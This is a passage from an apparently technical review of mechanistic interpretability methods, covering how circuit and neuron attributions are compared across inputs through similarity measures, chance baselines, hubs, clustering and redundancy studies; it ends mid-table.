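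This is a form of path patching, so the shares of several heads may not add up to the whole effect. It also holds only the copied content fixed, so a head's share excludes effects from changes in where the head attended.

Yao and colleagues applied the method to copies of the model saved during training. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the model already got 99% of the sentence pairs right. At that stage, most of the important neurons sent their signal through head 7 in layer 15 or received it from there. By the end of training, most of them used head 7 in layer 13 instead, and accuracy was still 95%.

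Many of the neurons at the subject's position stayed the same while the route changed. Of the 21 neurons that were enough for half of the effect at step 18,000, 18 were still in the corresponding set at the end. Comparing only which neurons were involved would have shown a largely stable circuit and missed the change of route.

Yao and colleagues assembled a small circuit by hand from ten neurons at the subject's position, head 7 in layer 13, and eight neurons at the last position. They then gave these components the activations they have when the subject's grammatical number is reversed. This moved the model's preference between the verb forms 83% of the way to its value for the other subject. Doing the same to that head and every neuron in the relevant layers at those positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons, moved it 88% of the way. Some of the anti-agreement neurons at the last position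 opposed the correct verb, so even this small circuit contained signals that partly cancelled each other.

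## Comparing a neuron's attributions across inputs

A neuron's attributions on two inputs are two lists of scores, each with one score per upstream component. The lists are easy to reduce to a single similarity number, but that number depends on the formula, the threshold and the choice of components. It is also hard to interpret without knowing how similar the lists would be by chance and how much they vary for reasons unrelated to the computation.

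### Measures of similarity

The most common measure is Jaccard similarity, also known as intersection over union (IoU). For two attribution sets $S_A$ and $S_B$, it is the number of components in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J = \frac{|S_A \cap S_B|}{|S_A \cup S_B|}$$

Jaccard similarity ignores the size of the scores once they pass the threshold. Weighted Jaccard similarity uses the scores $a_i$ and $b_i$ themselves, but only works if none of them is negative. Cosine similarity also allows negative scores, and ranges from −1 to 1:

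$$J_w = \frac{\sum_i \min(a_i, b_i)}{\sum_i \max(a_i, b_i)}, \qquad \cos = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Rank correlation sorts the components by score on each input and measures how well the two orders agree.

In the earlier example, the target's activation is 2.5 on both inputs. The contributions of $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are 3, 1 and −0.5 on A, and 0, 3.5 and 0 on B.

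| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard, threshold of 20% of the positive contribution | {$u_1$, $u_2$} and {$u_2$} | 0.5 |
| Jaccard, threshold of 30% | {$u_1$} and {$u_2$} | 0 |
| Weighted Jaccard | positive scores | 0.15 |
| Cosine | all scores | 0.31 |
| Rank correlation | order of all scores | 0 |

The two Jaccard values differ because $u_2$ supplies 25% of the positive contribution on A, which passes the first threshold but not the second. With only three components, one borderline score determines whether the inputs look half alike or completely different. A single score matters less in larger sets, but it is still sensible to report the similarity at several thresholds.

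The measures also treat overall size differently. If every contribution on a third input is half of what it is on A, the cosine similarity and rank correlation with A are both 1. The Jaccard similarity is also 1 if the threshold is a percentage, but the weighted Jaccard similarity is 0.5. Cosine similarity seems better for checking whether the neuron's activation came from the same mixture of sources, since a weaker activation from the same mixture shouldn't count as a difference.

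Rank correlation is probably the worst choice for a large network. Most of the components contribute almost nothing, so most of the ranking is close to arbitrary. In Dhawan's tests on the fly's visual system, a mismatched baseline harmed the full ranking much more than the top 20.

Jaccard similarity also has a maximum below 1 when the sets differ in size. A set of 10 and a set of 28 can't score above 10/28, or 0.36, even if the larger contains all of the smaller. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) therefore also reports directed containment, the fraction of one circuit that appears in the other. At the 20% threshold, all of B's attribution set is in A's, but only half of A's is in B's.

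### Chance and hubs

If two sets of $n$ components come at random from a total of $N$, they share $n^2/N$ components on average. Their expected Jaccard similarity is approximately

$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{n}{2N - n}$$

Two random sets of 500 neurons out of 10,000 share about 25, so their Jaccard similarity is about 0.026. The similarity depends only on the fraction of components in each set, $n/N$, so two random sets that each contain half of all components would score about 0.33.

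*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), a study of hidden triggers in language models, uses the hypergeometric distribution to test whether the overlap between two sets of ten attention heads could be due to chance. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, so two random sets of ten share 0.7 heads on average. Two sets that share four heads have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.25, but random sets would share four or more about 0.2% of the time.

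However, circuits can overlap far more than expected by chance and still share few edges. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares circuits from 7,561 defensible combinations of analysis choices. Their mean Jaccard similarity was 0.14, about 45 times the chance level of 0.003 for circuits of 200 edges, but the median pair had only 4% of its edges in common.

The formula also assumes that every component is equally likely to be in a set, which is rarely true. Some components, often called hubs, contribute on almost every input. Suppose that 400 of the 500 neurons in each set are hubs that are always active, and the other 100 are drawn at random from the remaining 9,600. The sets then share about 401 neurons, and their Jaccard similarity is 0.67. Without the hubs, the similarity is about 0.005. The hubs therefore account for almost all of the difference between 0.67 and the chance level of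 0.026.

The cosine similarity between two inputs' attributions can be high just because one component contributes a lot on both. If three components contribute 10, 2 and 0 on one input and 10, 0 and 2 on another, the cosine is 0.96, but it falls to 0 without the first component. This is a good reason to exclude the special opening token from attributions, as Arora and colleagues did. Another remedy is to measure each component's contribution relative to its average activation, so that a component with the same activation on every input contributes nothing.

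However, removing hubs isn't always right. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) traces learned features in language models that write to, read from and manage a store of notes. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the circuits for writing and reading shared two features in late layers and had a Jaccard similarity of 0.091, the score that two circuits of 12 features would get by sharing two. The paper interprets the shared features as a common way to represent content, and they may well be the most interesting part of the comparison. A hub that is active only during memory tasks may be a real shared mechanism, while one that is active on all text is not very informative about any particular pair of inputs. A researcher can tell the two apart only by also looking at unrelated inputs.

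A random baseline can take hubs into account by drawing high-scoring components more often. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, did this for transformers that predict the next step of a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They compared the circuit that explained a normal network's output with the circuit that explained the output of a network in which training had kept 75% of the weights at zero. The circuits' ten strongest groups of connections had a Jaccard similarity of 0.163, barely above the 0.155 from weighted random draws.

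The ten attention heads with the most connections had a similarity of 0.666 when the software broke ties in numerical order, but only 0.028 when Sheng and Fu broke them at random. Many heads had equal scores, so numerical order tended to select the same low-numbered heads in both networks. Ties could easily have the same effect on attributions to a hidden neuron. If only six components have non-zero scores, a "top ten" must include four with scores of zero, and the software may choose the same four on every input.

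### How much attributions vary anyway

Low similarity between a neuron's attributions on different inputs is only informative if repeating the analysis on the same input gives higher similarity. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits vary when the model and the task stay the same. All their circuits explain model outputs, not the activations of individual neurons.

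The exact effect of patching an edge in GPT-2 Small, measured separately on each input, often had a standard deviation across inputs of about half its mean. With EAP, which approximates these effects using gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The variation in EAP scores is therefore partly real and partly added by the approximation.

Even the real variation can make attribution sets look very different. Suppose that many edges have an average effect close to the threshold, and that each edge exceeds the threshold on half of the inputs, independently of the others. For two inputs, a quarter of these edges then appear in both sets and three quarters appear in at least one, so the Jaccard similarity is 1/3. Yet both inputs are examples of the same task, and the model may use the same method on each.

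Méloux and colleagues then used EAP-IG to build circuits from altered versions of the data. One alteration was bootstrap resampling, which draws a dataset of the original size at random with replacement, so some inputs appear more than once and others not at all. The averages below cover GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. Circuit error is the fraction of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

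| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard similarity | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

So a similarity of 0.56 between circuits for two different tasks could be as high as the similarity between two circuits for the same task. Oddly, resampling the same data changed the circuits more than paraphrasing it did. But the rows aren't strictly comparable, because there were no paraphrases for subject–verb agreement, a task on which the circuits often failed.

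Changes in method had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, changing how EAP-IG averaged the scores and which replacement values it used reduced the similarity to 0.086 on the task of completing a year with a later one. The two circuits had 28 and 10 edges, so they shared three. On the John-and-Mary task, two circuits with 6 and 9 edges shared only one, for a similarity of 0.071. But every circuit for that task disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs. It isn't very surprising that circuits that mostly fail also differ, so these numbers are a poor guide to how much good circuits vary.

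Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard similarity exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. None of the averages in the table meets this standard. Even a high value needs to be compared with chance. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits from the same network twice, the strongest groups of connections had a similarity of 0.78 to 0.80, but random sets of the same size scored 0.75 to 0.77 in the 75% sparse network. The random scores were presumably this high because there were few groups to choose from.

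Attribution on a single input involves no sampling, so repeating it with the same settings gives the same scores. The relevant variation comes from changes that should not matter, such as rewording a sentence without changing its meaning. If a neuron's attribution sets on two paraphrases have a similarity of 0.5, a similarity of 0.45 between two sentences with different meanings is not evidence that the neuron's activation is computed differently on them.

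### Nodes, edges and positions

Comparing nodes rather than edges can change the similarity score as much as the choice of formula does. Suppose neurons $a$ and $b$ feed into neurons $c$ and $d$, which feed into the target. On one input, $a$ drives $c$ and $b$ drives $d$. On another, $a$ drives $d$ and $b$ drives $c$. The same five neurons are involved both times, so the node similarity is 1. Only two of the six distinct edges, those into the target, appear on both inputs, so the edge similarity is 0.33.

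*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel et al., 2026) compares the nodes and edges of circuits that explain the ratings five language models gave to text. The tasks included judging grammar, sentence similarity and restaurant reviews. In Gemma-3-12B, the 200 strongest edges for any two tasks had about half or more of their heads and MLP layers in common, but the edges themselves always overlapped less.

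The gap was wider in the study's two larger models, which used mostly the same components across tasks, but their edges overlapped less. Feldhus and colleagues think that larger models have several equivalent routes for the same judgement, so the top-ranked edges vary with the data sample. Another possible reason is that 200 edges are a smaller fraction of a larger model's graph, which lowers the overlap expected by chance and leaves more edges close to the cutoff.

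Comparing the circuits from two random halves of each task's data gives an upper limit for the similarity to expect between different tasks, and random edges give a lower limit. For the 100 strongest edges in Qwen2.5-7B, the similarity between halves was 0.76 for judging grammar and 0.44 for judging which of two answers is better, while random edges stayed below 0.07 throughout. A similarity of 0.44 with another task would therefore be a clear drop for judging grammar but no drop for judging answers.

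Token positions in two sentences of different lengths have no natural match, so Feldhus and colleagues treat an edge between the same two components as the same edge wherever it occurs. Merging positions makes comparison possible, but it can hide an important difference. In "The key to the cabinets", a head might copy grammatical number correctly from "key" or mistakenly from "cabinets", and both cases can produce the same edge.

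Circuits for different tasks usually overlap less when they are made of smaller units. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares circuits for tasks such as arithmetic, Boolean logic and science questions. In the Gemma-2 models, EAP-IG circuits made of heads and MLP layers had similarities of 0.62 to 1.00, and the circuits for Boolean logic and the John-and-Mary task were identical. Circuits made of neurons never exceeded 0.19 in any model, except for two closely related sets of science questions, which scored 0.35 to 0.56. Chance can't explain the difference if the circuits contain similar fractions of the available units. Two tasks can both need an MLP layer while using different neurons among the thousands within it.

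Some comparisons also discard the sign of a contribution. If two components contribute 2 and 1 on one input and 2 and −1 on another, a threshold on absolute values puts both components in both sets, for a Jaccard similarity of 1. Cosine similarity, which keeps the signs, is 0.6. Counting the second component as a shared cause seems wrong, because it raised the target's activation on the first input and lowered it on the second.

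Similarity also depends on the depth of the trace. At a threshold of 30%, the attribution sets for A and B do not overlap, but if $u_1$ and $u_2$ share a source further back, tracing another layer could raise the similarity from 0 to 1. A score for the layer below therefore measures similarity only in the last step of the computation.

Even when two sets contain the same component, it may be doing different things. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, try to detect this by looking inside each component. For every task, they compute how the model's loss would change with the component's weights, using many paraphrased prompts, and keep the few directions that explain 95% of the result. If the columns of $U_s$ and $U_t$ are these directions for tasks $s$ and $t$, and $r_s$ and $r_t$ are their numbers, the overlap is

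$$\frac{\lVert U_s^\top U_t \rVert_F^2}{\min(r_s, r_t)}$$

The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $U_s^\top U_t$. The overlap is 1 if one set of directions spans the other. Two random sets of 10 directions in a 100-dimensional space have an average overlap of 0.1, so the method counts an overlap as significant only if it exceeds 95% of the overlaps between random sets. It then multiplies the overlap by the geometric mean of the component's importance on the two tasks, so a component with importances of 0.9 and 0.01 keeps less than a tenth of its overlap. This is a better test of shared use than membership in two sets, although similar gradients don't prove that the component performs the same function in both tasks.

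### Clustering the inputs of one neuron

With many inputs, checking whether they fall into groups is more useful than comparing every pair. Dreyer and colleagues designed PURE to find such groups for a single hidden neuron. For example, the neuron that responds to both dogs and mazes should receive one pattern of contributions on dogs and another on mazes.

PURE works as follows:

1. Find the 100 images that activate the target neuron most strongly.
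2. For each image, score every neuron in the layer below with gradient times activation. This gives one list of scores per image.
3. Sort the lists into $k$ clusters with k-means, which alternates between assigning each list to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the average of its lists.
4. Treat each cluster as a separate "virtual neuron". To classify a new image, compute its scores and find the nearest centre.

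Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on neurons in the penultimate layer of three image classifiers, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. They treated each filter as a neuron and ranked images by the filter's strongest response anywhere in the image. PURE split one neuron into a part for lipstick and a part for boars. It split another into two much more similar features, white spots on dark round objects and white spots on birds' wings. Other neurons seemed to have a single meaning, such as the texture of coral.

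To measure how well the clusters matched visible differences, PURE cropped each image to the part relevant to the neuron and turned the crop into a list of numbers with CLIP, a separate network trained to match pictures with text. Good clusters should have small CLIP distances within them and large distances between them. By this measure, PURE's clusters were better than those from an earlier method that groups images by the activations of the target neuron's layer, for two to five clusters and in all three networks.

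Comparing attributions makes sense because activations respond to everything in the picture. One neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, but its images also contained aeroplanes or boats. These changed the activations of other neurons and made images with similar pieces of horizon seem far apart when compared by activation. Gradient times activation gives a score near zero to anything that barely affects the target neuron, which removes most of this irrelevant variation.

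PURE assumes that each feature has its own subgraph of the network. If a network recognises dogs from the front and dogs from the side through different neurons, PURE would split one feature into two. If both of the target neuron's features depend on the same polysemantic neurons in the layer below, PURE would fail to separate them. The number of clusters doesn't reveal either problem, since k-means always returns as many as the user asks for, even for a neuron with only one feature.

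Visual agreement also doesn't prove that the clusters correspond to different computations. As an ideal reference, Dreyer and colleagues clustered the same crops with DINOv2, another separate image network, and these clusters scored slightly better than PURE's. DINOv2 receives only the crops, with no information about which ResNet neurons drove the target, so the score must measure whether the crops look alike rather than whether the ResNet processed them alike.

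An intervention would test more directly whether each cluster has its own mechanism. If it does, ablating the lower neurons that score highest on dogs should reduce the target's activation on dogs and leave it almost unchanged on mazes. If both activations fell, the two clusters would share causes despite looking different. Dreyer and colleagues suggest tests in controlled settings and clustering by full circuits as future work, and both would help. For now, PURE is good evidence that attributions can separate a neuron's meanings, but weaker evidence that each cluster has its own mechanism.

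### Other things to cluster

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, also groups the inputs of one hidden neuron, but in a language model. If $h$ is the vector that the MLP layer receives and $w$ holds the neuron's input weights, the neuron embedding is the list of their products, coordinate by coordinate:

$$e = h \odot w$$

The entries of $e$ add up to the neuron's value before its nonlinearity, apart from the bias, and so do the direct contributions of upstream components. The neuron embedding divides this total by coordinate, but doesn't show which components produced each coordinate's value. Two inputs on which different heads wrote the same vector would therefore have identical neuron embeddings but completely different attribution sets.

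Foote ran GPT-2 Small on 10,000 texts and, for each neuron, kept the first 100 or fewer that reached at least 75% of the neuron's maximum activation. This captures more variety than taking the strongest 100. The method then merges texts into clusters, using one minus cosine similarity as the distance, until the clusters are more than 0.5 apart. Unlike k-means, it doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. One neuron had six clusters, and another had a common use and a rare one, in a ratio of almost 50 to 1. A person reading only the top few examples would probably have missed the rare use.

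Clustering by $h$ alone gave a typical distance of 0.31 within clusters and 0.63 between them, while neuron embeddings gave 0.21 and 0.73. The neuron embedding clusters appear better separated, but each method measured distances between its own vectors, and multiplying by the weights changes all the distances. An independent measure, such as CLIP, which PURE used, would have made the comparison more convincing.

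*NeuCEPT* (Vu, Nguyen and Thai, 2022) groups inputs that a model assigns to the same class, such as pictures of a single goldfish and pictures of a shoal. To explain the model's output, it looks for a small set of neurons whose activations carry a layer's information about that output, then clusters the inputs by those activations. It doesn't use attribution scores. Some of the neurons it finds have low average activations, so a ranking by attribution might leave them out.

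NeuCEPT has the advantage of a test in which the researchers had an idea of the right answer. They trained a network to recognise individual digits, then retrained it to say only whether a digit was even or odd. They expected it to keep using the individual digits, and the clusters did recover them. But this mainly shows that the selected neurons carry information about the digits. Vu and colleagues point out that a network can contain a pattern without using it for a prediction, so ablations would be needed here too, to test whether the network uses that information.

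CODEC groups the channels (filters) of an image classifier by how they contribute to the output. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) used integrated gradients to compute each channel's contribution to the highest logit on 50,000 images. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these contributions. Its learned features, or "modes", are sets of channels that tend to contribute together. An image can have several modes, whereas PURE assigns each image to one cluster.

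In the intermediate layers of ResNet-50, these modes matched image classes better than modes built from activations and were more useful for guiding interventions. Removing the 2% of channels that mattered most for black widow spiders greatly reduced the network's accuracy on that class but barely affected other classes. This drop in accuracy is stronger evidence than visual similarity because it shows that the network needed those channels. In principle, the same procedure could target a hidden neuron, and the modes would then be groups of upstream neurons that drive it together.

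Melander and colleagues also found that a channel in an early layer often raised the output in some parts of the image and lowered it by similar amounts in others. These contributions could cancel, as with opposing paths, so the channel's net contribution could greatly understate its effect. In later layers, the positive and negative contributions were less closely related.

ADAG groups neurons instead of inputs. Arora and colleagues describe each neuron on a given prompt with an attribution profile, which consists of two lists. One has the contribution of each input token to the neuron, and the other has the neuron's contribution to each of the highest output logits. If two neurons' input lists have a cosine similarity of $p$ and their output lists have a cosine similarity of $q$, the similarity of the neurons on that prompt is the harmonic mean

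$$\frac{2pq}{p + q}$$

with negative values of $p$ or $q$ counted as zero. Two neurons with $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.1$ score only 0.18, although the ordinary average would be 0.5. If they respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions, they score 0.

On questions about state capitals, this almost eliminated clusters that mixed neurons with opposite effects. With 64 clusters, pairs of neurons with opposite effects made up 0.0% of the pairs within clusters, compared with 10.3% for k-means. But the clusters were not very distinct. Their silhouette score was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, where a high score means that items are much closer to their own cluster than to others.

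We can't directly compare a neuron's profiles on two unrelated texts, because the entries of the input list are positions in a particular prompt. ADAG instead compares two neurons within each prompt and averages the results over the prompts where both are in the circuit. If they are never in the circuit together, ADAG sets their similarity to zero, even if they do the same job on different prompts.

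## Experiments in which different components do the same work

Redundancy is the main reason why two circuits having few components in common may not mean that the network processes their inputs differently. In the OR example, $t = \min(1, u_1 + u_2)$, {$u_1$} and {$u_2$} are both faithful circuits for the same activation on the same input, but their Jaccard similarity is 0.

Which of the two a search finds can depend on tiny differences. ACDC, the search method that uses real patching, tests edges one at a time. It removes an edge $e$ from the current circuit $C$ if this leaves the output close enough to the full model's:

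$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{full}} \,\|\, p_{C \setminus \{e\}}\big) < \tau$$

Here $\tau$ is a threshold for the KL divergence. A similar rule for the OR target tests $u_1$ first and removes an input if doing so changes $t$ by less than 0.05. If $u_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = 0.9$, removing $u_1$ lowers $t$ to 0.9, so the search keeps $u_1$ and then removes $u_2$. If $u_1 = 0.9$ and $u_2 = 1$, it removes $u_1$ and keeps $u_2$.

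A network that has ten such pairs of edges and needs one edge from each has 1,024 minimal circuits. Two of these circuits picked at random share five edges on average, out of 15 that appear in at least one of them, so their similarity is about 1/3. Integrated gradients splits the credit equally between redundant edges, but applying a cutoff to the scores can still produce different circuits if many of those edges score close to the cutoff.

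### Small networks with many valid explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested every circuit in it and found many that always gave the same answer as the full network.

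They then looked for ways to interpret each perfect circuit's neurons as logic gates. An interpretation assigns some activations of a neuron to 0 and others to 1. It is consistent if applying the gate to the interpreted inputs always gives the same result as running the network and interpreting the neuron's activation. A single circuit often had several consistent interpretations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that carry its intermediate values. More than one algorithm computes XOR. For example, a network could combine "a or b" with "a and b", or it could combine "a without b" with "b without a". To test a match, they swapped the candidate neurons' activations between inputs and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. They tested two algorithms on the XOR network, and each matched perfectly in several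 places.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The second case may not be a real conflict, because a redundant network could run one algorithm in two places. Two different algorithms can also both pass an intervention test, which is more worrying because even a perfect score may not show which one the network uses.

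These networks are tiny, and XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a circuit has to handle only four cases correctly to count as perfect. A harder task would rule out more candidate circuits. On the other hand, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* points out that the number of valid explanations in these experiments grew dramatically with network size.

Méloux and colleagues discuss one response, which is to accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. This may be enough for control, but it doesn't help determine whether two inputs go through the same computation.

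### Copying common and rare words

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests for the same problem in language models by keeping the task fixed and changing only how common the words are. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should predict the target next, because the target followed those words the first time.

In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from a single frequency band, based on how often they occur in the models' training data. A fifth condition, the control, mixed the four bands according to their natural frequencies. All the words were lowercase single tokens, and word length was matched across the bands. ACDC was run three times per condition, with new prompts each time, on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This gave 75 circuits, whose nodes were whole attention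 heads and MLP layers. The four larger models got at least 92.9% of the prompts right in every condition, while the smallest got 30% to 67%.

At first, the models seemed to treat common and rare words differently. In all five models, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable. Circuits for rarer words were also larger in the four largest models.

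The researchers then tested whether the differences mattered. They took the edges shared by all five conditions as a core and added the edges specific to one condition. For example, if the edges specific to rare words have a special role in processing those words, adding them should improve accuracy much more on rare words than on common ones. The table shows overlap as Jaccard similarity and accuracy gains as fractions of prompts.

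| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Gain on own condition | Gain on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

Adding one condition's edges raised accuracy on other conditions 81% as much as on that condition in the smallest model, and 97% as much in the largest. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03. The paper calls this mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialization".

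These gains seem inconsistent with another of the paper's results. In all five models, adding the edges from one condition to the core closes the whole gap between the core and the full circuit on that condition, to two decimal places. Yet the paper also reports that edges from a single condition add almost nothing once the circuit includes the edges that appear in at least three conditions. Perhaps either group of edges can fill the same gap, or perhaps the researchers added more than the edges unique to one condition. Either way, the edges the search selected for one condition helped the others almost as much.

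In Pythia-1.4B, the strict core, which contains only the edges that appeared in all five conditions, reached just 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. In the four larger models, using the edges that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit. Requiring an edge to appear in every condition therefore excludes much of the mechanism, as one would expect if the search picks among redundant edges. Repeated searches on the same band also selected different edges. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of the edges recurred in all three searches, but the circuits did equally well on each other's test prompts.

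The shared edges are also consistent with a copying mechanism. Earlier research found that transformers copy using two kinds of heads. A previous-token head records at each position which token came before it. An induction head then finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed. In Pythia-1.4B, all 25 heads with the induction attention pattern were in the strict core.

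Finally, the researchers ran the full models and swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the prediction followed the swapped stream at least 94% of the time. Swapping within a band worked equally well, to within 0.004. However, the swap worked best late in the model, for example at layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B, and never in the first three layers. By a late layer, the stream may already contain the answer, so the experiment is good evidence that the bands represent the answer the same way, but weaker evidence that they compute it the same way.

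One result fits the paper's conclusion less well. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92.1% of the prompts with more common words right, but circuits from the two more common bands got only 71.7% of the prompts with rarer words right. The paper attributes this to the larger size of the circuits for rarer words, which is plausible but doesn't explain why copying rare words takes more edges.

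### Keeping edges or keeping components

These results depend on edge-level evaluation, which restores exactly the edges the search selected. Many studies instead use source-level evaluation, which restores all of a component's outgoing edges if at least one of them is in the circuit.

The graph for Pythia-1.4B has 80,581 edges from 409 sources, or about 197 per source. If a circuit includes five edges from a head, source-level evaluation may restore almost 200. If a sparse circuit has edges from most components, this evaluation therefore restores nearly the whole model.

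Source-level evaluation raised the strict core's accuracy by 85 percentage points in Pythia-1.4B and 22 points in Pythia-70M, compared with edge-level evaluation. So a researcher who used source-level evaluation would have thought the incomplete core was nearly perfect.

Source-level evaluation also hides differences between circuits. In the earlier example where $a$ and $b$ swap which of $c$ and $d$ they drive, source-level evaluation restores all four edges on both inputs, so the two circuits become identical. A transfer test would succeed whether or not their original difference matters.

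### A task with two known routes

A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have detected one. The researchers therefore built a task in which a single token at the start of the prompt, the cue, selects one of two rules. Under the first rule, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy what followed it. Under the second, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table memorised in training.

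Of ten small transformers trained on this task, seven learned both rules. In six of those, removing attention heads from the later layers impaired copying but not recall of the memorised answers, while removing the MLPs impaired recall but not copying. These experiments preceded the search for circuits and showed that the six networks used different components for the two rules.

Circuit components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. Their transfer score was −0.056, compared with 0.81 to 0.97 for the frequency bands on the same scale. In a test with two options, the circuit for one rule answered 58% of the other rule's prompts correctly. Circuits from repeated searches for the same rule transferred almost perfectly.

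Overlap also correctly reflected the difference between the rules here. It fell from 0.789 within a rule to 0.211 between rules, but by at most 0.032 between frequency bands. Low overlap alone is misleading, since copying circuits from Pythia-1.4B had a similarity of only about 0.37 and did much the same work. A large drop from the overlap between repeated searches on the same kind of input is better evidence of a real difference. Still, this control is an easy case, because the two rules depend on entirely different kinds of component.

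### Subject–verb agreement, and what the test could miss

The researchers repeated the main comparisons on subject–verb agreement, using prompts with a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. They searched for another 75 circuits and focused on three frequency bands with matched word lengths.

Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated searches on one band. Transfer scores were 0.94 to 0.99, and the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. But circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger this time, and the asymmetry in transfer reversed in four of the five models. This supports the idea that the asymmetry in the copying task came from circuit size. The researchers didn't repeat the swaps between bands or the source-level comparison.

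The transfer test on the copying task had an 80% chance of detecting a same-band advantage of 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model, so it could miss smaller effects. The researchers found an advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 in every model. They attribute it to their use of activations from corrupted prompts, because it disappeared when they set the ablated edges to zero. That isn't very convincing for the three largest models, because zero ablation reduced their accuracy to near chance, which left little room for an advantage to appear. Mean ablation preserved more accuracy and also showed no significant advantage, though the core itself collapsed in those models.

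The search also merged token positions, so it could miss cases where common and rare words use the same edge at different positions. A separate check found that the positions at which the shared edges matter differ slightly between the bands.

The nodes were whole attention heads and MLP layers, so the paper makes no claim about specialisation inside them, which is a more important limit for studying hidden neurons.

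### Overlap and transfer between different language tasks

A model can copy common and rare words by the same rule, so it isn't too surprising that circuits transfer between frequency bands. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared tasks that differ much more. They wanted to know whether language models handle the form of language separately from reasoning and knowledge of the world, as some neuroscientists argue the human brain does.

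They chose five formal tasks, such as verb agreement and the plurals of invented words, and five functional ones, such as tracking which object is in which box and naming a country's capital. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that reached at least 85% faithfulness on each task. They then measured how much each pair of circuits overlapped and how faithfully each circuit performed the other's task.

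| Pair of tasks | Median Jaccard similarity | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Overlap barely distinguished the groups, and clustering the tasks by overlap mixed formal and functional ones. Clustering them by cross-task faithfulness grouped the formal tasks together, separate from the functional ones. The same division appeared more clearly for circuits of whole components and for circuits of what the paper calls neurons, meaning coordinates of the components' outputs rather than units inside the MLPs.

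Overlap counts every edge equally, while transfer depends mostly on the edges with large effects. Suppose two circuits have ten edges each and share two, so their Jaccard similarity is 2/18, or 0.11. Each circuit could still do much of the other's work if the shared edges carry most of the effect on both tasks, but not if they carry almost none of it. Hanna and colleagues therefore prefer cross-task faithfulness, although they warn that it favors components that improve performance on a task and can miss those that reduce it.

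Some of the overlap was also uninformative. Every circuit contained every MLP layer, and almost all the edges common to every task connected one MLP to another. Removing these edges cut the circuits to half their size or less, but the median similarity fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

The transfer result is about relative differences, since a circuit for one formal task typically recovered only about a tenth of the model's behaviour on another. The low overlap between formal tasks may well reflect mostly different computations. But low transfer can also understate how much two tasks share, because a circuit that lacks a few necessary edges can fail even if it contains most of the right mechanism. For example, the strict core in Pythia-1.4B contained all the heads with the induction pattern but reached only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy.

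### Arithmetic in digits, words and sentences

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, made a similar comparison but controlled the inputs more closely. They gave five models the same arithmetic problems in digits and in words. They also asked the models to spell out an expression without solving it, or to say which part to calculate first. Other tasks tested grammar and word meaning. Their main circuits contained the 2.5% of edges with the highest EAP-IG scores.

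Structural overlap was generally low, but it was relatively high between arithmetic in digits and arithmetic in words. The table gives the faithfulness of circuits from Qwen3-8B on five of the ten tasks.

| Circuit found on | Arithmetic in digits | Arithmetic in words | Spelling out | What to calculate first | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
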